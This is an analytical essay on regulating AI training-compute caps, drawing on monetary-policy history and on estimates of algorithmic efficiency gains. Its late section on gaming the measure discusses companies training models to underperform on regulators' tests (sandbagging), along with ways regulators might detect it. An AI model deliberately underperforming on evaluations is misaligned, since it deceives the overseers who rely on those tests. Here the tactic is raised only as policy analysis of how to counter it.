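Reviewers could abandon a schedule for reasons other than time inconsistency, and those reasons call for different remedies. Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, trace uncertainty about climate regulation to strategic interaction between governments and firms, learning about costs and damage, and political volatility. Only strategic interaction involves time inconsistency. The overbuilding model helps distinguish it from the other two sources and from lobbying.

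Lobbying raises B by persuading or pressuring reviewers to care more about idle capacity. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to press risk assessors to find their systems safe, and considers it difficult to build an institution that can resist. Lobbying makes time inconsistency worse, and in some models it is the only cause. But impartial reviewers whom nobody had lobbied would still have a B above zero if they thought waste was bad for society, and that is enough to cause the problem. Banning all contact between reviewers and companies would therefore not remove it.

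New information changes s. If researchers discover that models at the present cap are much safer than anyone thought, the cap should rise. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for this, because the best plan can specify in advance how policy will respond to later observations. Reviewers who follow such a plan keep their promise even when they raise the cap. But reviewers who give in to the temptation will probably cite new evidence too, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they raised the cap because of the evidence or because chips were sitting idle.

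A change of government alters A and B together, because new ministers care about different things. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration affects people's expectations immediately. Companies may therefore build for the cap they expect under the next government, even if everyone fully trusts the current reviewers.

A review body has a time-inconsistency problem if the same reviewers, with the same values and evidence, would choose a different cap simply because companies had built more data centres.

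In at least one formal model, a body that reviews compute caps would not face the same temptation. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who limits how fast a firm may scale up a risky technology, and who learns about the dangers both by letting the technology grow and by waiting. The regulator might fail to carry out an announced policy for three reasons: the firm might act strategically to influence later policy, the regulator might learn enough to dismiss the possibilities that justified the original policy, or the regulator might lose its incentive to follow through once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit that adjusts to the evidence avoids all three problems while guaranteeing the best possible result in the worst case, and that no other policy does both. Because the regulator would still choose to follow this limit later,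 it doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

This favors expert review, but the firm in their model doesn't buy capacity in advance, so the regulator never has to decide what to do about unused chips. In effect, they assume that m is zero. Their proof suggests that revising a cap as evidence arrives does no harm in itself, and that problems arise when reviewers also care about investments companies have already made.

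### A gain that lasts

The comparison with money has a serious weakness. A central bank with discretion ends up with higher inflation and no benefit in return, whereas a higher compute cap lets companies train better models, which bring customers lasting benefits and generate income. A government that keeps the cap high may simply prefer these benefits to additional safety. In that case it doesn't have the central bank's problem, and binding it to a schedule would only stop it from doing what it wants.

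The reply is that governments knew when they announced the schedule that a lower cap would mean weaker models, and s already reflects that. If they valued stronger models more highly, they should have announced a higher cap from the start. Something has gone wrong if they accept losing those models in January but find the loss intolerable in December, when the only change is that companies have bought chips.

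A promise can be time inconsistent even when breaking it brings a lasting gain. Cancelling the patent on an existing drug, for example, makes the drug permanently cheaper. In *Credible carbon policy*, Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2003) apply the same reasoning to carbon taxes, borrowing explicitly from monetary theory. They attribute the problem to governments with several objectives and to irreversible energy investments. Once firms have built low-carbon plants, a government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Those who pay less for energy are better off, but firms that expect the cut won't build the plants.

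The reply works only if governments had good reasons for choosing s. If they set the cap in a panic, or badly underestimated what stronger models could do for medicine, lenient reviewers would correct the mistake and a commitment would preserve it. Economists can say, without settling many arguments about values, that 2% inflation with no extra output is worse than no inflation. But the claim that 10^24.5 is worse than 10^24 depends entirely on how people weigh the products against the danger.

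The lasting gain also makes the temptation harder to dismiss. Blinder denied that central bankers have the unrealistic aim of too much output, but an ordinary dislike of waste, or a wish for the benefits of better models, would be enough to tempt reviewers of a compute cap.

### Pressure to be too strict

Reviewers could also set the cap too low, especially after an AI system had caused serious harm. The public would blame them for whatever they had allowed, while few people would notice the products that a low cap had prevented. In the model, greater concern for safety (a higher A) only moves the cap closer to s, so reviewers would go below s only if they misjudged it or worried about blame for its own sake. Lowering the cap after an incident is right if the incident revealed an unknown danger, because s has then fallen, but it is an overreaction if the incident revealed nothing new. Finke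 adds that some groups may work to keep limits in place even after safe development has become possible.

Sunk investment can also tempt governments to be too strict. Suppose a government wants more data centres and promises not to lower the cap for five years. Once companies have built them, the government no longer needs the promise to attract investment. It can lower the cap and still have the data centres for other uses. Investors who anticipate this will hesitate to build, a problem that Brunner and colleagues call investment hold-up. Whether a government ends up too lenient or too strict depends partly on how much it cares about the owners' losses.

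*All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that can't commit to a future carbon tax. The government ends up with either no tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels, depending on the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources. Investors foresee the result, so neither outcome leaves them with worthless assets. If something similar happened with compute caps, the problem would be hard to detect, because companies that correctly predicted lenient reviewers would have little unused capacity.

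### What companies would do under a schedule they believed

In the example, companies that believe the schedule build enough capacity for runs of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^25.5, or about a third as much. The real reduction might be greater, because the model treats m as fixed. One reason to build above the expected cap is the hope that reviewers will raise it, and a company without that hope would leave itself a smaller margin.

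Companies might also start safety work earlier. If reviewers tend to raise the cap when chips sit unused, companies can get a higher cap by buying more chips. A schedule that allowed exceptions only for companies that could demonstrate safety would make safety research the better investment. felipecalerof proposes something similar for a limit on research compute, which regulators would raise for companies with an approved safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The exceptions would have to be part of the original plan, and companies would have to believe that reviewers would grant no others. A carbon tax depends on trust in the same way. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004) explain in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* that firms don't invest in clean technology if they expect the government to cut the tax.

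Gan's model of compute allocation illustrates why the timing of safety work matters. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If companies proceed at full speed, the modeled chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. Moving a constant share of compute from customers to safety research reduces this to 57.7%. Concentrating the safety research early on, with the same total loss to customers, reduces it to 51%, because early discoveries protect against every later danger. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose several other inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. In the model, a regulator dictates how companies divide their compute, whereas a cap schedule could only encourage them to do safety work sooner.

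A schedule that companies trust would also make planning easier. A company has to decide years ahead how much capacity to lease, and how much of it should suit training rather than serving customers. With the schedule, it knows the largest training run it may perform in each year of the lease. Under expert review, it has to forecast the reviewers' decisions as well as the technology.

This certainty shifts some of the risk from companies to the public. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares rules that fix how companies allocate their compute with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Fixed allocations let companies know when each level of capability will arrive, but the danger depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling limits the danger and lets the dates vary. A preset decline schedule is like the fixed allocations in that it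 lets companies plan but leaves the danger uncertain. If algorithms improve faster than the schedule's designers assumed, companies can keep to their building plans while the models they may legally train become more capable than the designers intended.

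## What does a preset decline schedule cost when efficiency gains are unpredictable?

A preset decline schedule requires a forecast of how fast training methods will improve. Milton Friedman's rule of constant money growth also required a forecast, and such forecasts failed for central banks that targeted the money supply around 1980.

### Constant money growth

Friedman's rule rests on an identity:

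**MV = PY**

In the equation MV = PY, M is the quantity of money, P is the price level and Y is real output, so PY is total spending on the country's output. V is velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on that output. The equation is always true because economists calculate velocity by dividing PY by M. For small changes, it means money growth plus velocity growth equals inflation plus output growth.

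If output grows by 3% a year and velocity doesn't change, money growth of 3% keeps prices stable. If velocity instead rises by 3%, the same money growth brings 3% inflation. If velocity falls by 3%, total spending stops growing, so either prices fall or firms produce less than they could. Under the rule, the central bank can allow for a steady trend in velocity by choosing a different fixed rate of money growth, but it has to know the trend in advance. Friedman usually suggested between 3% and 5% a year, and cared less about the exact figure than about keeping to it.

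For two decades, American velocity, which is national output divided by M1 (cash and checking accounts), was easy to predict. It rose from about 3.7 in 1959 to 7.5 in 1981, or just over 3% a year.

### When velocity changed course

In October 1979, the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began seriously targeting money growth. It set target ranges and let interest rates move as far as needed to meet them. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, but the policy caused a recession in which unemployment reached 10.8%.

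By then velocity had left its trend. From 1981 banks across the country could pay interest on checking accounts, and as inflation and interest rates came down, people gave up less by leaving money in them. Velocity fell to about 6.5 by 1987, when the old trend would have taken it to 9. In 1986 alone M1 grew by 17%, yet consumer prices rose by only about 2%. A central bank that had fixed money growth in 1981 on the assumption that velocity would keep rising would have left total spending more than a quarter below its plan six years later. (The real shortfall would probably have been smaller, because people economise on money when it is scarce.)

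The Federal Reserve stopped giving M1 much weight in October 1982, stopped setting a target range for it in 1987, and downgraded the broader measure M2 in 1993. The Bank of Canada dropped its own M1 target in November 1982. Its governor, Gerald Bouey, suggested that M1's unreliability had forced the decision.

Britain's government came closest to a preset decline schedule. In March 1980 it published target ranges for the growth of sterling M3, a broad measure of money, starting at 7–11% in the first year and falling by one percentage point a year to 4–8% in 1983–84. Sterling M3 grew by about 19% in the first year, partly because the government soon abolished a penalty on banks whose deposits grew quickly, and business that had moved elsewhere to avoid the penalty came back into the figures. In 1982 ministers raised the coming year's range from 5–9% to 8–12%. They suspended the target in October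 1985 and set none from 1987. Inflation still fell, from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. The money figures had made policy look lax during a severe squeeze.

Friedman objected that nobody had tried his rule, since American money growth became more erratic after 1979 instead of steadier. That's true, but steadier growth wouldn't have stopped people from moving their savings into checking accounts. In 2003 he told the *Financial Times* that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success. The best case for money targets is probably Germany, where the Bundesbank set them from the mid-1970s until 1998 and inflation was low, although the bank missed its targets in about half of those years.

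### Efficiency in the place of velocity

The effective cap has the same form as total spending in Friedman's identity. Regulators set the legal cap, as a central bank sets the quantity of money, but they care about the legal cap multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and they can only guess at efficiency. If the schedule divides the cap by g each year while efficiency rises by a factor of a, then after t years

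**effective cap = starting cap × (a/g)^t**

The effective cap stays constant only if the legal cap falls by the same factor each year as efficiency rises. Suppose the schedule divides the legal cap by three every year, so that a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, it will be 216 times its starting level by then. Developers who obey the cap could then train models that would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The effective cap would be eight times its starting level, even though the legal cap had fallen by 96%.

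*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Across that range, the same schedule leaves the effective cap anywhere from unchanged to 400 times looser after two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Effective cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
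| 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 11 | 37 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 44 | 296 |
| 60 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

*Effective cap relative to its starting level, if the legal cap falls threefold each year.*

AI efficiency gains are harder to forecast than the velocity of money was for central banks. U.S. velocity missed its old trend by between five and six percentage points a year, which was enough to end the use of M1 as a target. If a schedule expects efficiency to triple in a year and it rises sixfold instead, the schedule is off by 100% after that year. Changes in velocity can also reverse, as they did in the 1990s, but researchers keep the better training methods they discover. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse.

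### How fast is efficiency rising?

The most careful recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They then needed to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. To do so they looked at families of models whose developer had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so that only compute could explain the differences within a family. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among the most capable models, the part that compute couldn't explain rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

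**a = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6**

The 0.168 is the weak point because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The estimated efficiency gain is 5 times a year for Llama and 4 for Llama 2, but 20 for Llama 3.1, and nobody knows why it differs. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

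Scher (2025), who is also the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, he found the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and fitted a line through the points. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. In one of his examples, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba did better on tests than one the company had released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise about 40-fold in a year.

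A commenter pointed out that when Scher kept only the models with the most certain compute figures, the estimated efficiency gains at single capability levels ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000 times a year, a spread that makes the method look unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to test. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and models that reason at length before answering save training compute by using more each time they are run. Scher forecast a gain of 20 times for the next year, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2 and 200.

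Researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. An earlier paper led by Ho (2024) produced the often-quoted figure of a threefold gain each year, but it covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, up to 2023. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a cap set below the level of existing models, as in MIRI's draft, because those larger models are already available for this kind of training.

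Ho criticized the whole literature on efficiency gains, including his own work, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy after a year or two, so every estimate relies on little data. One critic showed that the growth rate in the 2024 paper could be up to nine times too fast. Ho still thinks efficiency grows severalfold a year, because different methods agree on at least that much. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

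He also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, and that some of the rest depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the transformer that underlies today's language models and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run, so some past efficiency gains may have come from larger runs rather than new ideas. According to Epoch AI, the work implies a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, although this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from very small experiments.

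This matters more for a falling cap than for most uses of these numbers. The estimates come from a period when training runs kept growing. Under the schedule, training runs would shrink, and developers would lose part of any advantage that depends on scale. The historical rates may therefore overstate a, which would make a schedule based on them too tight.

### Efficiency gains may be speeding up

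More recent evidence points the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace of improvement was about twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

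Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the stronger part of the case.

Even a modest acceleration in progress makes a preset schedule badly wrong, because it multiplies the exponent. If researchers make progress twice as fast, they fit two years of gains into one, so the yearly efficiency factor is squared, from 3 to 9 or from 10 to 100.

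Efficiency may accelerate more than overall AI progress does. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If overall progress doubles in pace while compute grows as before, methods must account for all of the increase. If methods previously accounted for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast. If they accounted for two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. If a schedule cuts the cap threefold each year to offset a threefold yearly efficiency gain, and efficiency then improves two and a half times as fast, the effective cap rises 27-fold in two years.

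Forecasters had not expected this. Mowshowitz records that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had also expected little speed-up.

How far a cap would slow efficiency gains depends on what causes them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI explains less than half of the acceleration once this is counted. If he is right, a government that limited research computing as well as final training runs could slow efficiency gains and make them somewhat easier to forecast. A cap on final training runs alone would do less, and might even push researchers towards efficiency, since it would be the only legal way left to build a stronger model. The velocity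 of money also responded to policy, since the Federal Reserve's success against inflation was one reason people held more money.

### Choosing a slope

The best rate of decline for a preset schedule depends on whether it is worse to set the cap too low or too high. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that a cap set too low leaves "a huge amount of value on the table", a cap set too high is very dangerous, and nobody knows how high is too high. They favour caution but don't estimate how much worse one mistake is than the other.

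Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cap that is too loose costs nine times as much as one that is too tight by the same factor. A cap ten times too loose is then nine times as bad as one ten times too tight. Now consider making a schedule slightly steeper. If efficiency turns out to grow faster than the schedule assumes, the change saves nine units of cost. If efficiency grows more slowly, it adds one. The steeper slope is worth choosing as long as

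**9 × P(efficiency outruns the schedule) > 1 × P(it does not)**

The two sides are equal when the chance of being outrun is one in ten, so the best slope is the 90th percentile of the forecast. In general, if looseness does harm L and tightness does harm T, regulators should choose the percentile L/(L + T). Shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order when running out costs more than having stock left over.

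Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, so the 90th percentile is 50 and the cap should fall 50-fold each year. The interval is symmetrical around 10 on a logarithmic scale, so treating the forecast as a bell curve on that scale makes slopes easy to compare.

| Yearly fall in the cap (g) | Chance that the effective cap loosens | Average cost after one year | Effective cap after two years if a = 10 |
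|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 83% | 5.2 | 11 times looser |
| 10-fold | 50% | 2.2 | Unchanged |
| 50-fold | 10% | 1.0 | 25 times tighter |
| 200-fold | 1% | 1.3 | 400 times tighter |

*Cost of 1 = a cap ten times too tight.*

The threefold schedule does badly because its designers would be treating a low estimate of efficiency gains as the central one. A tenfold schedule uses the best guess, but its loss is still more than twice that of the 50-fold schedule, because half of the time it lowers the cap too little, which is the more harmful error. A 200-fold schedule also has a higher loss than the 50-fold one, so the argument for caution has a limit.

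Both the nine-to-one ratio and Ho's interval are uncertain. If a cap that is too loose were only three times as bad as one that is too tight, the right slope would be the 75th percentile, or about 23. If it were 99 times as bad, the slope would be about 190. Scher's wider interval gives 200 even at the nine-to-one ratio. Ho's interval also doesn't account for METR's finding. If his best guess of 10 described the earlier pace and progress everywhere had since doubled, efficiency would now be rising 100-fold a year, and even the 50-fold schedule would be loosening in effect. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, efficiency would be rising about 25-fold a year, which the schedule would more than offset.

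### What the margin costs

A schedule set at the 90th percentile of efficiency growth is tighter than necessary nine times out of ten. If the cap falls 50-fold a year, it drops from 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^22 after one year and 4 × 10^20 after two, low enough that ordinary hardware could exceed it. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a developer at the limit after two years can build only what 4 × 10^22 FLOP would have built at the start. A cap meant to allow million-dollar training runs would then allow only the equivalent of a run costing about $40,000 in the starting year. If efficiency merely doubled each year, the effective cap after two years would be 625 times too tight.

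What people would lose depends on the rest of the regime. Under the one Barnett describes, they could keep using existing models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, because the cap applies only to training. They would lose the successors to these models, including ones with up-to-date knowledge. They would also lose large scientific models, unless these fell under an exemption for narrow and safe domains. The loss would grow every year as existing models became more outdated and the permitted new ones got weaker.

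The margin also makes the schedule harder to keep. In the overbuilding model, reviewers are tempted to relax the cap when it leaves companies with idle capacity. A company whose data centre matched last year's cap would have 50 times the capacity that this year's cap allows. With the weights used before, reviewers would want to set the cap about seven times too high, compared with 1.7 times on the threefold schedule. They could usually justify relaxing it, because the cap would be too tight in most cases.

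### Sudden jumps

The analysis so far assumes that efficiency grows at a constant, unknown rate, but in practice some gains arrive in jumps. According to one estimate collected by Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM for training runs of the size common in 2017.

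A smooth schedule can't follow a jump in efficiency, even when it gets the average right. Suppose efficiency triples every year and also jumps tenfold once in five years. The average gain is 4.75 times a year, and a schedule that declines at that rate ends the five years at the right level. But if the jump comes at the beginning, the effective cap is immediately ten times too high and takes the full five years to recover, so the public bears years of extra danger. If the jump comes at the end, the effective cap tightens steadily until it is ten times too low just before the jump, and developers lose years of useful models. No constant rate of decline avoids both problems.

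A steeper slope builds protection over time but offers almost none at first. If the cap falls 50-fold and efficiency rises tenfold each year, the margin grows fivefold annually. The schedule could then absorb a tenfold jump after about 17 months and a 77-fold jump after two years and eight months. Regulators who want protection from the first day must also lower the starting level. MIRI's draft does this to some extent by starting well below the frontier. But to absorb a 77-fold jump immediately, a cap that would otherwise start at 10^24 would have to start at about 1.3 × 10^22.

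Efficiency jumps are sometimes more gradual than they look in hindsight. The transformer's advantage was only about sixfold in the smallest experiments and grew as developers scaled it up, which they couldn't do under a falling cap. Ho and colleagues found that someone extrapolating the trend in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. This evidence is somewhat reassuring about the jumps seen so far, but less reassuring about a new approach that works well at small scale from the start. A schedule written beforehand would keep lowering the cap at the old rate while developers trained the models it was supposed to prevent.

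## Can the cap be tied to measured efficiency?

Regulators could write a formula that lowers the cap by as much as measured efficiency has risen, instead of fixing the cap's path years ahead from forecasts. Monetary economists made a similar change after the money targets of the early 1980s failed. Most economists who favour rules today want a central bank to respond to new data in a way it has set out beforehand.

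### The Taylor rule

The best-known formula comes from John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, who published it in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993):

**i = π + 2 + ½(π − 2) + ½y**

Here i is the interest rate the central bank should set, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap in percent. The first 2 is the real interest rate that Taylor assumed would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy, and the 2 in brackets is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above its natural level, the formula gives

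**i = 4 + 2 + ½(4 − 2) + ½ × 1 = 7.5**

so the bank should set a rate of 7.5%. If inflation rises by another point, the interest rate goes up by 1.5 points, and borrowing becomes half a point more expensive after inflation. A bank that raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation would make borrowing cheaper in real terms just when it wanted people to spend less.

Taylor's formula closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions between 1987 and 1992, although nobody there was following it. Taylor didn't want officials to apply it mechanically, and expected them to depart from it in special circumstances such as the 1987 stock market crash. The Fed treats it as a benchmark and regularly publishes what several such rules would prescribe, so outsiders can see how far it has departed from them.

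Two departures from the formula have caused long arguments. Taylor blames the Fed for holding interest rates too low from about 2003 to 2005, which he thinks fed the housing bubble. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, replied in 2015 that the formula fits those years much better with a different price index and twice the weight on the output gap. The doubled weight would raise the answer in the example to 8%. They disagreed mainly about what to put into the formula.

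By early 2022 the departure was much larger. Prices on the Fed's preferred measure had risen by about 6% in a year. With output near its natural level, the original formula gives an interest rate of 10%, but the Fed's rate was still close to zero. Officials had expected the pandemic inflation to fade on its own, and their strategy since 2020 allowed some inflation above 2% after years below it. Critics think the Fed would have acted sooner if it had taken the rules more seriously. The Fed's defenders point out that inflation fell in 2023 without a recession, which makes a rate of 10% look excessive in hindsight.

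### Indexing wages, taxes and benefits

Indexation, a simpler kind of formula, ties an amount to a published statistic. In the late 1970s, about 60% of American workers under large union contracts had clauses that raised their pay with consumer prices. The United States has indexed its income tax brackets since 1985. Before then, someone whose pay only kept up with prices could end up in a higher bracket, so taxes rose without a vote in Congress. A constant compute cap similarly loosens without a vote as efficiency improves.

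A badly drafted index can do damage quickly. A 1972 law made American Social Security benefits rise automatically with prices, but its formula for future retirees counted inflation twice, once through the benefit table and again through their wages. Costs grew far faster than intended, and Congress had to rewrite the formula in 1977.

Jo Anna Gray (1976) and Stanley Fischer (1977) worked out when indexing helps. Suppose the central bank creates too much money and prices rise by 5%. Fully indexed wages also rise by 5%, so labour costs firms the same in real terms and nobody loses a job. But suppose prices rise by 5% because oil has become scarce. After firms pay for oil, each worker's output is worth less to them, so real wages need to fall if firms are to keep everyone employed. Indexed wages rise with prices anyway, and firms cut jobs. Full indexing therefore protects employment from monetary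 shocks but worsens the job losses from real shocks. The best degree of indexing is partial and depends on which kind of shock is more common.

The statistic itself may also be wrong. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. More than half of the error came from new products and better quality, which the index was slow to reflect. An error of that size is hardly noticeable in one year, but it compounds, and the commission calculated that the resulting overpaid benefits and undercollected taxes would add nearly $700 billion to the national debt within ten years.

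### An indexed cap

The formula below applies Taylor's idea to compute. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any treaty draft.

**yearly change in log₁₀(cap) = −(measured efficiency gain) − ½ × (effective compute above target)**

Both terms on the right are in powers of ten. Suppose efficiency has risen sixfold over the year, or 0.78 on this scale, and effective compute was 0.3 above target, or about twice what regulators wanted. The first term is −0.78, which cancels the year's efficiency gain, and the second is −0.15, which removes half of the existing excess. The total change is −0.78 − 0.15 = −0.93, so the cap falls about 8.5-fold, from 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^23. If measurement is accurate and efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, the excess shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15 and then 0.075.

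Tying the cap to measured efficiency handles an acceleration or a sudden jump much better than a preset schedule does. If efficiency rises 60-fold in a year, the cap falls 60-fold at the next adjustment, even if nobody predicted the rise. But until then, developers can use the whole gain. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the cap is adjusted yearly, the effective cap rises sixfold before each cut. Monthly adjustments would limit the rise to about 16%.

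The drafters would have to state exactly when to measure the excess. The example measures it just after the previous adjustment. If regulators measured it at the end of the year instead, it would already include that year's efficiency gain, and the formula would count part of the gain twice, much as the Social Security formula did with inflation. The cap would eventually be about six times too tight after each cut.

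Gray and Fischer's result also carries over. An efficiency gain that only makes the same models cheaper to train resembles a monetary shock, and the formula should cancel it. A change in how dangerous those models are resembles a real shock. The target should rise if researchers found a reliable way to monitor AI systems, and fall if somebody showed that permitted models could help design a pathogen, but the formula would not adjust it in either case. It might even move the cap the wrong way. If a training method tripled efficiency and made models easier to monitor, the formula would cut the cap to a third of its level, although the case for a cut had weakened.

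Partial indexing is less attractive here than it is for wages, because efficiency almost always rises, while price surprises go in both directions. If the formula's first term cancelled only 80% of a sixfold annual gain, that term alone would let the effective cap rise by 43% a year. The second term would eventually stop the rise, at about twice the target.

### Late and inaccurate data

Economists usually test monetary rules on revised data published years later. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides instead tested the Taylor rule on the data officials had at the time. He found that its recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data and matched the Fed's decisions less closely. The main difficulty is measuring the output gap, the difference between actual output and its natural level, because nobody can observe the natural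 level. If officials believe output is 6% below that level when it is only 1% below, the rule sets the interest rate 2.5 percentage points too low.

In later work, Orphanides argued that this had happened in the 1970s. Productivity growth had slowed, but officials took years to recognise it and believed that the economy had much more room to expand than it did. If they had applied the Taylor rule to their estimates, they would still have made much of the same mistake.

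Algorithmic efficiency is at least as hard to observe. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and every estimate depends on how much compute each model took, which companies usually keep secret. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. An outside estimator replying to backslashN had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one family of Claude models, then concluded that some of them probably took less than 10^26.

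If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor every year, the error would cancel out and an index would still measure yearly gains correctly. A growing error is more harmful. If estimates were accurate in one year and three times too high two years later, a true sixfold yearly gain would be measured as about 3.5-fold, and the cap would fall too slowly.

The second term of the formula can limit such errors, but only if regulators measure the excess separately, for example by testing what models at the cap can do. If they calculate the excess from the same faulty efficiency figures, effective compute will appear to be on target while it actually drifts further away. The table assumes that efficiency rises sixfold a year but the index records only a fourfold gain.

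| Years | Excess calculated from the same index | Excess measured separately and correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times too loose | 1.5 times too loose |
| 3 | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 7.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 58 times | 2.2 times |

Data can also arrive late. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, taken before later training makes it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders saw the change in trend nine months after it happened. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, and a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into an efficiency gain, so the factor of seven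 shouldn't go straight into a formula. But the delay matters whatever the exact figure. If efficiency rises sixfold a year and the index runs six months behind, the cap is about 2.4 times too loose. If efficiency rose 36-fold a year, which is twice the pace on a log scale, the cap would be six times too loose.

Governments could require companies to report compute and new methods promptly. The AI Futures Project's international plan would make all methods public, which would give the index better data. backslashN sees a danger in this because the plan relies on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use the methods. The less compute a strong model takes to train, the sooner someone with unmonitored chips could train one from published research.

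### Gaming the measure

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Britain's money supply targets later became a standard example. Economists now usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

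AI companies currently want their models to score well on public tests, but an indexed cap would give them a reason to do badly on the regulator's tests, since a smaller measured gain means a higher cap for everyone. Overstating their compute would achieve little, because nobody may legally use more than the cap. They could hold back their best models, or train them to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators could probably detect sandbagging in tests of AI research ability by training the model a little further on the tested tasks, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of it. It also recommends private tests that companies haven't seen.

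OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a limit that wouldn't require anyone to measure efficiency. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by their models' pretraining loss, or by perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as proposing that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A company with a better training method would reach the limit with less compute, so the limit wouldn't need adjusting for efficiency.

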